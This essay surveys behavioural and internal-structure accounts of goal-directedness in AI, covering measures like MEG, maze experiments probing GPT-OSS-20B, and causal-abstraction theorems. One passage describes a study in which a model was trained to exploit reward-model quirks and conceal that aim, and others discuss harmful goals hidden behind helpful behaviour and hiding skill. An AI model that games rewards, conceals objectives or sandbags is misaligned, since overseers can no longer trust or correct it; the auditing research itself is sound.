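In 2020 Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that we should define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. Goal-directedness is the property, possibly of degree, of acting for the sake of some outcome. Shah had asked whether powerful AI systems must have this property, and whether they would be safer with less of it. Shimi wanted a definition that would help to answer these questions. His argument runs as follows:

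1. We want to know how goal-directed a system is because this helps us predict how safe it is and how well it competes with other systems.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on the system's complete behaviour, or policy.
3. Systems that differ in goal-directedness also differ in safety or competitiveness.
4. Two systems with the same complete behaviour are equally safe and competitive, so they must be equally goal-directed.
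5. Our definition should therefore refer only to complete behaviour.

If Shimi is right, whether a system is goal-directed doesn't depend on whether it contains a huge lookup table or a little person making decisions, as long as it behaves the same way. He still thinks researchers should study a system's insides, because nobody can observe its complete behaviour and often all we have is the program. We should use the program to compute how goal-directed the system is, much as we might work out a bridge's strength from its plans, but we should define "goal-directed" in terms of behaviour.

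### Objections to the argument

Critics quickly attacked the step from what we want to predict to what we use to predict it. One argued that even if the property we want to predict depends only on an object's size, the property we use to predict it may also depend on how red the object is. For example, we can predict a fever from an infection, but two people with identical fevers may have different infections. Similarly, if a goal is a *cause* of behaviour, two systems with different goals could behave alike. The same critic also doubted the third step, because an AI system without goals could still be dangerous in the way a nuclear weapon is, by making large and irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop.

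Dennett rejects the claim that patterns can't be causes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more New Yorkers will believe that lunch is free. Changes in what passers-by take the sign to mean predict crowd size better than changes in its lettering do. Dennett says that if altering one thing reliably alters another, the first is a cause, even if we can describe it only in terms of beliefs.

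If wanting cheese is nothing more than a pattern in the machine's behaviour, it can still explain a single action. The machine turned left because it wanted cheese, and it would have turned right if it had wanted something on the right. Wanting cheese explains the whole pattern less well, because saying that the machine goes to the cheese in *every* maze because it wants cheese only restates the pattern. Saying that it searches a map would give a reason, but the table machine doesn't search a map.

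Another critic compared goal-directedness with anger. People can be angry without hitting anyone, hit someone in a boxing gym without being angry, or pretend to be angry. We would probably never have understood anger if we had tried to define it by behaviour. Shimi replied that if he only wanted to know whether someone would punch him, he wouldn't care whether the person was angry or pretending, as long as both would act the same way in all situations. This is a fair point about prediction, but it doesn't show that the person who pretends is angry, and most of us have other reasons to care about the difference.

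The critic also argued that lookup tables shouldn't shape our ordinary concepts because, outside such fantasies, two generally intelligent systems that always behave alike will almost certainly think in much the same way. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket engineer that an engine isn't really longer than a door handle, because both would shrink to the same length at the speed of light. This is a good reason not to base how engineers talk about goals on the table machine. But it doesn't show that goals are internal, because a case too remote to count can't be used against Shimi either.

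The critic's practical example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The full program searches through many possible games before it moves, but one of its networks can play well without searching. It would be hard to tell the two apart by watching a few games, yet knowing which one searches helps us predict how each will play in new positions. Shimi could accept this, because the two differ in their complete behaviour, and we look inside only to find out how they differ.

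People also disagreed about whose goals mattered. AI safety researchers often say they want to build AI that does what people want, so a useful concept of goals has to apply to human beings, and nobody cares about human desires only in order to predict competitiveness. Shimi answered that a theory should eventually cover people, but that it was better to start with simpler systems. When someone raised Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, he thought he could avoid it.

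Shimi conceded that his argument from prediction probably failed. He kept the intuition behind it, that two systems with the same behaviour should count as equally goal-directed, but admitted he had no conclusive case for it. He also came to think he had misunderstood his opponents. They could agree that only behaviour matters and still hold that nobody can say *which* behaviour matters without thinking about what goes on inside the system.

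In a later restatement, he claimed less. He denied being a behaviourist, since he was happy to attribute beliefs and desires to machines as Dennett does. He now argued that researchers worry about a certain range of behaviour, such as resisting correction, and need to describe it more clearly. He added that even a definition in terms of internal structure would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in these ways. This seems right, but someone who thinks that goals are internal can accept all of it.

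Shimi's first step also faces a difficulty, because anyone who already knew a system's complete behaviour would not need its goals to predict it. Goals are useful for prediction because we know only part of a system's behaviour and want to extend that knowledge to new cases. Dennett can reply that the pattern would still be worth having, since even someone with the whole table of 10^58 rows would gain by noticing that a sentence can summarise it.

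### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Their first example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. It can go towards the cheese or away from it. We suppose that cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese is worth −1. Since a mouse may pursue a goal without always succeeding, we need a model for every level of competence. Each model should reach its level while being otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing else about the mouse. For a single choice, the models all have this form:

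π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β *U*(*d*′, *s*))

Here *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected value of making choice *d* when the cheese is in position *s*, and the sum runs over all the available choices. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more often it chooses the cheese. MEG uses whichever β predicts the mouse best:

MEG = max_β E[log₂ π_β(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*)]

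The average E is taken over what the mouse actually does, and *n* is the number of choices. A model scores well if it gave high probability to the choice the mouse made.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.9, which requires a β of about 1.1. Its average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing scores log₂ 0.5 = −1, which is about 0.53 bits lower.

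| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

Dennett's rule also saves roughly 0.53 bits per dot when one dot in ten is wrong, or about 480 bits over 900 dots. In both cases, an error rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the benefit, because we don't know in advance where the errors will occur.

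A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Under either scoring rule, the perverse planner gets the same score as a competent seeker of cheese, and anyone who holds that goals are patterns in behaviour will say the two have the same goal.

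Doubling the value of every result doesn't change the score, and an agent that can't affect an outcome scores zero for it. The highest possible score grows with the number of choices the agent makes and the number of options it has for each. A maze machine with five possible moves can score at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for each move. The measure is therefore best understood as the amount of evidence that an agent isn't acting at random, and a longer task can provide more of it.

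### What the measure leaves open

If we don't know an agent's goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts its behaviour. But we have to exclude the short-sighted planner's reward for its own moves, which would perfectly predict any agent that never acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues do this by defining utility over selected features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. But if we leave out the feature the agent cares about, the goal-directedness score may be misleadingly low.

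They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and in each case measured the best policy for the new goal. Its score for the true goal fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's movements, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than its real one predicted its movements better.

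Someone who identifies goals with patterns may answer that the narrower goal is the agent's real one, whatever the programmers intended. But that answer depends on where the agent starts, since it might head for different squares if we put it near the far end of the goal region. The measure covers only the situations in which we observe the agent, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice takes them to different parts of the grid. They suggest that true goals may be those that still predict behaviour when circumstances change. This fits Shah's view of what we mean by a goal, and it brings the measure closer to covering the agent's complete behaviour.

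They also prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. For example, if the mouse can affect what it eats only through where it ends up, its score for position is at least as high as its score for the meal. This makes the measure practical, because we needn't look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. But it also means that a high score can't show that the agent wants something for its own sake.

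### Separating willingness from ability

A clumsy agent that tries hard may score lower than a skilful one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the agent's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result possible with the agent's abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow. Suppose a program has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the program can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

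To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues test each skill separately. In the tower task, the program can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. They first have the program estimate only the height of one block, then simulate the towers it would build if its estimates were always that accurate. In other tasks, the program divides blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or builds the towers while random actions and passages from Wikipedia interrupt the work.

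They tested eight language models in March and April 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan them. The models ranked roughly the same across the tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to its estimated ability.

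This method can help with the chess player who loses every game. If he solves hard chess problems in a newspaper, lack of skill alone doesn't explain his defeats. His complete behaviour shows both his ability and his willingness, so the distinction between them is compatible with the view that goals are patterns in behaviour. But the method only works if he tries his best at the newspaper problems. If he hides his skill everywhere, he will look like a fully motivated but incompetent player.

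A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a more serious worry about other goals. A system with harmful goals may behave helpfully because this serves those goals, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable. A defender of the pattern view can answer that such a system would behave differently if it thought nobody could stop it, and that this is part of its complete behaviour. The defender then has to deny that a system could have harmful goals and still behave helpfully in every possible circumstance, which seems a small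 concession. But the answer doesn't help testers much, because they can't create every circumstance.

### Impossible goals and fine distinctions

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with goals that an agent can't reach or can't avoid. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese scores no better than one wandering about. Similarly, a stone that wanted cheese would score the same as one that didn't. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse can't do better or worse at reaching the black hole, even if it wants to be swallowed.

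MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero in all three cases, which they would take as a lack of evidence. The first case isn't much of a problem for the view that goals are patterns. The mouse's policy includes running to cheese if we put some in the empty maze, whereas the stone would do nothing in any maze.

The stone and a paralysed mouse have the same policy, because neither can move, but the mouse may want cheese very much. Pointing out that the mouse would go to the cheese if it recovered doesn't separate them, because recovery would change its insides, and a stone with suitable changes would go to the cheese too. The difference between them seems to be something going on in the mouse now. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases, because it takes ability into account. But a stone's actual, random and best possible results are all the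 same, so the method's formula gives 0/0.

Rajcic and Søgaard's second objection is that we can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to tell which conditions belong to it. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, this kind of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour.

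The mouse's policy determines the answers to many of these questions, and we can find them by offering it mozzarella or making it wait. Others may have no answer. A mouse that has never encountered mozzarella may hesitate, and there may be no fact about whether it wanted cheese in general. That would be a reason to call its goal vague rather than to deny that it has one.

A third problem arises when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we must model what each expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This limits what we can measure in practice, but it doesn't show that the mice lack goals. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something doesn't prove its absence.

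They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the model we use to describe it, and that several interpretations may be equally good. Dennett accepts much of this, but he denies that patterns exist only in the observer's mind. Anyone who bets that the mouse will go to the cheese will make money, unlike someone who bets according to its horoscope. The observer's interests affect the choice of goal, options and range of situations, but once these are chosen, the score of 0.53 isn't a matter of opinion.

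### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

People who disagree about whether a machine can really want anything may still agree about its behaviour. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers them a common vocabulary by describing language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it, and quasi-desires are defined similarly.

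Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is exactly what an interpretivist says about belief. Chalmers presents it only as a definition of a new word, not as a theory of belief. In Congdon's examples, the language model Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important, and it once seemed to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. We can say this without deciding whether Claude has beliefs or desires of the human kind.

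Chalmers's prefix "quasi" leaves open whether these states are genuine. In another summary of the lecture, he says that language models are *at least* quasi-agents, so they may be more. An interpretivist will say that every quasi-desire is a desire, while someone who thinks that desire requires a certain internal structure, or experience, will say that only some are.

Some critics think the prefix "quasi-" makes it too easy to forget how unlike people these systems are. If a model expresses one opinion today and the opposite tomorrow, it may not be stable enough for us to interpret it as holding either. Chalmers also has to say which system has the quasi-desires. He argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. If so, two conversations with the same model involve two quasi-agents, which could have different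 goals.

Both maze machines quasi-want the cheese, and the measures of MacDermott and Everitt apply unchanged to quasi-goals. The paralysed mouse has no quasi-desire for cheese, or at least none that its behaviour could support. If it still wants the cheese, some desires aren't quasi-desires, and no theory based only on behaviour can include them.

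## Goals as internal structure

If a paralysed mouse can want cheese, its desire must be something inside it. Many AI safety researchers similarly think that an agent that can move has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and the agent uses that representation to choose its actions.

### A goal and a process that pursues it

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay that came out of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The part that holds the goal should be fairly compact, and the process should work in many environments. Dennett asked only that talk of goals help us predict behaviour, but the essay also requires it to help us predict the agent's internal mechanism.

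The essay compares goal-directed agents with two kinds of automaton. A deterministic automaton is in one state at a time, while a nondeterministic one can follow several possibilities at once. Suppose an automaton reads a string of *a*s and *b*s, whose length isn't given in advance, and must report whether the tenth letter from the end was an *a*. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states, because it can start counting at each *a* in case that letter is the tenth from the end. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last ten letters, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states. The two give the same answer for every string. By the essay's definitions, the larger automaton is behaviourally nondeterministic, because the simplest description of its answers is a nondeterministic automaton, but mechanistically deterministic.

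Similarly, the table machine is goal-directed only behaviourally. The searching machine is also goal-directed mechanistically, because its search follows a rule to stop at the cheese. If an engineer changed that rule to stop at a bell, the machine would take the shortest route to the bell in every maze. To make the table machine seek bells, the engineer would have to rewrite the whole table.

If the engineer moved the cheese's mark on the map instead of changing the stopping rule, the searching machine would also set off in a new direction, but only because it was mistaken about where the cheese was. The next picture from the camera would correct the mistake, whereas a new stopping rule would last. We can therefore use the mechanism to separate what the machine wants from what it believes. This account requires only internal structure, not anything absolutely intrinsic.

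### What the mechanism adds to the policy

The mechanism could distinguish the two accounts of the chess player who loses every game. A player who wants to lose would correctly predict his opponent's replies and look for a line that ends in his own checkmate. One who wants to win but plays badly would look for his opponent's checkmate and keep overlooking replies. If two such players would make the same move in every possible position, they may be an example of the same policy with different goals.

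Shimi objected in a comment on the MIRI essay that two real maze-solvers, one using good rules of thumb and the other using systematic search, would behave differently in some situation. He is probably right, but this doesn't settle the case of the chess players, who are assumed to always make the same moves.

The essay also conjectures that an agent that reliably achieves complicated goals in diverse environments will contain an explicit goal and an explicit search. But it raises the possibility that a large enough collection of rules of thumb could do as well, in which case a very capable agent might have no part that we could identify as its goal.

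A system can represent something without having a goal, as a map does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the right dispositions.

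Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which break a task into steps, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. However, a user sets the agent's task, the agent may remember nothing in the next session, and a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. The first objection seems weak, because an employee can sincerely pursue a goal set by an employer. The instability is a more serious problem. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent, much as Chalmers argues, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different answers. Inspecting the model might help decide between these explanations.

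### Equal answers from different networks

The two maze machines are imaginary, but trained networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks that had learned to add as we do on a clock, where ten plus five is three. One kind of network placed the numbers around a circle and added by rotation, like moving the hour hand five hours on from ten.

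The other kind of network found the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle and doubled its angle. The midpoint of ten and five lies in the direction of half past seven, and twice seven and a half is fifteen, or three o'clock. This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. These networks compensated by using several circles that arranged the numbers differently. Small changes in the networks' design or starting values determined which method they learned.

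Both kinds of network gave the right answers, but the midpoint networks were less confident about numbers nearly opposite each other. So the two kinds had slightly different policies if we count the probabilities as well as the answers. But someone who checked only the answers would not have discovered that there were two methods.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. People had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and the researchers trained others to reproduce the same pictures. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing a single connection could open or close the mouth, while changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because no single part of it represents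 the mouth.

This suggests a possible problem for the mechanistic account, though the networks only drew pictures and had no goals. An agent's representation of an outcome might be fractured in the same way. The agent could then pursue the outcome reliably without having the compact, separable goal sought in the MIRI essay.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for a goal in both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model. They gave it square grids drawn in text, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly and chose one move at a time. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting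 a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The pickup rate is consistent with the model wanting the key for its own sake, wrongly believing that the key would help, or following a habit.

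They trained small networks called probes to read the model's activity, which is a long list of numbers at each stage of its processing. One probe classified each cell as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 by 11 grids, it was correct for 75.7% of the cells. A simpler linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers, was correct for 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred, with several cells marked as the goal, but the most likely goal cell was on average less than two steps from the real one.

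To see whether the model's mistakes made sense on its own map, the researchers compared its moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded one.

| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
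| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze without loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a lack of effort. The last column supports this less than it seems to. In a fairly open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid can easily be right on an inaccurate map by chance. In mazes without loops, where only one direction is right, the figure falls to 37.4%. The real grid also accounts for the moves better than the decoded map does at almost every density. The researchers attribute this to the probe, which had to output a single cell for the goal even when the map was blurred.

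Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the mazes themselves. But random guessing is easy to beat, because paths often continue in a straight line, and a probe that detected only the next move could predict later moves much better than chance by repeating it.

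The accuracy of decoding the map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. As the model settled on a move, its activity seems to have carried less information about the grid and more about what to do next.

### Whether decoded information is a goal

Even a perfect map would not have shown that the model wanted to reach the goal square, because a model told to avoid that square would also need to know where it was. The map is more like a belief, and the plan probe decoded something closer to an intention. Either probe could succeed without finding a representation of the outcome the model was trying to bring about. The map probe also had no label for keys, so its results can't explain why keys attracted the model.

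Current methods have a general gap, according to The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, because probes capture only states that resemble beliefs. Chalmers would like researchers to keep a "thought log" for an AI system, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess", and to record how confident the system is that a move will win. He also allows that a state may get its content either from the information it carries or from how the system uses the state. For goals, use seems to matter more. A thermostat's reading and its setting are both temperatures, but the thermostat controls the heating to bring about only the setting.

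Information that a probe can find may also play no part in what a network does. Goldstein and Levinstein explain this with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes that could tell from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the network might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have worked out the board from that. To check, Li's team changed the part of the activity that seemed to represent a square. The network then predicted moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using its representation.

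The same kind of test gave a weaker result for GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues copied the model's activity from a run on one grid into a run on another, where the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing the activity in any one of three layers never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once did change the move when they did so at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is much like showing it another grid. The experiment therefore confirms that the model responds to the goal's position, but it doesn't identify a separate part that holds a goal.

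### Auditing a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested in 2025 whether investigators could discover an objective deliberately trained into a language model. They gave the model invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the quirks and to conceal its aim. It also exploited quirks left out of this later training, as we would expect if it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

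Four teams tried to identify the model's objective without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with the model failed.

The comparison doesn't show that the weights made the difference. The successful teams also had the training data, which described the quirks the model was exploiting, and some of their methods relied on searching that data or prompting the model to behave in revealing ways. Only one team was limited to conversation, so the result may also reflect that team's skill or luck. A better test would give some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights. The failure to find the objective by conversation leaves open whether the model's complete policy would have settled what the objective was.

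A more recent method is to train one language model to answer questions in plain English about the activity of another. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2026) used such "activation oracles" to detect undesirable tendencies that extra training had given a model. An oracle is more flexible than a probe because nobody has to decide in advance which feature to look for. But it can also do far more processing of its own, so we have more reason to ask whether its answer describes the model's activity or something the oracle inferred from it.

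### World models recovered from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seem to offer a way to establish facts about an agent's insides from its behaviour. They prove that any agent that can achieve a wide range of goals, including multi-step ones, must have learned a world model, by which they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that people also apply the term to programs that generate video. Othello-GPT's board wouldn't count as a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because it describes only the present position.

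Their agent sees the whole of a finite environment and receives its goal as an input. The proof uses choices much as Ramsey used bets. Suppose the searching machine's wheels sometimes slip when it tries to roll north from an icy cell. We ask it to choose between two goals, that at most 60 of its next 100 attempts succeed or that more than 60 do, and to signal its choice with its first move. A competent machine will choose whichever is more likely. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 60. If the machine changes its choice at about 70, its policy implies that the wheels grip about 70% of the time.

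Let *P* be the true probability of some result of an action, and *P̂* our estimate from the agent's choices. The agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, goals of 51 steps keep the error within 0.1, and goals of 201 steps keep it within 0.05. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly whatever the probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*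 (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

None of this shows that the agent contains a mechanism that anyone would call a model. We could enlarge the table machine's list to cover every goal and every history of moves. The theorem would then apply, because the list would give all the right choices and we could calculate the probabilities from them. But the machine would still only look up rows. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent therefore "contains" a model in the sense that its policy determines the model, which is a fact about behaviour.

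A table that covered long sequences of goals would be too large to build, so a real agent with such a policy must compute its moves, though not necessarily with a model and a search.

The theorem also doesn't help us discover goals. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal. Each requires two of the three, so an observer who has only the policy can't use the theorem to find the model or the goal.

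### Matching any network to any algorithm

If behaviour doesn't settle what an agent's goal is, examining its internal structure should settle it only if we can say what that structure is doing. A common test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm is *causal abstraction*. Researchers look for a mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps, change both in corresponding ways, and check that the outputs still agree.

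Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. If the network runs this algorithm, some part of its activity should represent whether the first pair matches. If we replace that part with the corresponding activity from a run in which the first pair had the opposite result, the network's answer should change.

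Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is worthless if the translation may be as complicated as we like. It will then match any network to any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- We could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with strings of text.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
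- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to correspond to the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The proof depends heavily on the second and third assumptions. Because each layer distinguishes all the inputs, the translation can compute what the algorithm would do with them. Because some activity produces every output, the translation can then select activity that gives the algorithm's answer. In effect, the translation runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

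Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They tested language models of several sizes on a task in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must name Juana. The two smallest models never learned to do this. Yet a flexible translation matched models of every size perfectly to an algorithm for the task before any training, when their weights were still random. The match held on examples not used to fit the translation, so it did not come merely from memorised answers. In the task with four items, however, one algorithm scored only about 50% with every kind of translation they tried, probably because even the most flexible one was too small.

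The result is closely related to Newman's objection. Ketland's theorem shows that a Ramsey sentence has little content beyond its observable consequences and the number of things there are. Similarly, this result shows that a claim about which algorithm a network runs implies little more than that the network gives the right answers and has enough distinct states in a suitable order.

Newman let us choose the relation, whereas causal abstraction fixes the relation as causation and tests what happens when we intervene on the network. But we can still choose how to group the network's physical conditions into states, as Putnam did with the rock. So Chalmers's requirement that a system also behave correctly under conditions that never arise is not enough unless we also limit the grouping.

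The table machine's row number carries all the information in the picture, so we could use an unlimited translation to extract "the route to the cheese" from it. A simple algorithm that first works out a route and then takes a step would then fit both the table machine and the searching machine. If the mechanistic account of goals allows such translations, internal structure tells us almost nothing beyond the policy.

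### What the restrictions assume

Researchers usually avoid this result by limiting the translation. Each limit depends on a view about how networks store information, as the experiments with four items show.

| Translation allowed | Assumption about the network | Match with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of individual neurons | Each step has its own neurons | Generally the worst |
| Linear | Each step has its own directions in the space of activity | Good in early layers, much worse in the third |
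| Flexible and nonlinear | None about how the network stores information | Nearly perfect in every layer for two of the three algorithms |

Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma in choosing how flexible a translation to allow. There is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, so a linear translation may miss things that a network represents. But a flexible translation may find things that the network doesn't represent, and they know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between. GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid is an example. The nonlinear probe recovered it far better than the linear one, so either the model stores the grid nonlinearly or the larger probe computed part of the map.

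One reason to favour linear translations, besides convenience, is that the next stage of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activity it receives, so it can use linearly stored information immediately. The network needs further stages to extract other information. Restricting ourselves to what later stages can readily use is like Lewis's restriction to natural properties, with the advantage that we can check it by examining the network. We still have to decide how many further stages to allow.

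We may not need a sharp limit on how flexible the translation can be. In a model with 410 million weights, a very flexible translation matched the algorithm at every point in training, even before the model could do the task. Simpler translations came close to a perfect match only after the model had begun to learn the task. So how simple the translation can be seems to be evidence about the network, even if the existence of a translation isn't. This makes running an algorithm, and perhaps having an internal goal, a matter of degree.

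The most convincing evidence for goals as internal structure would be a small change that redirected an agent without otherwise affecting its abilities. Suppose adding the same short list of numbers to GPT-OSS-20B's activations always made it take the shortest path to the key, in grids it had never seen. The list would contain no information about where the key or the walls were, so the skill in finding the key would have to come from the model. The change would have altered what the model used that skill for, just as a new stopping rule would send the searching machine to the bell.
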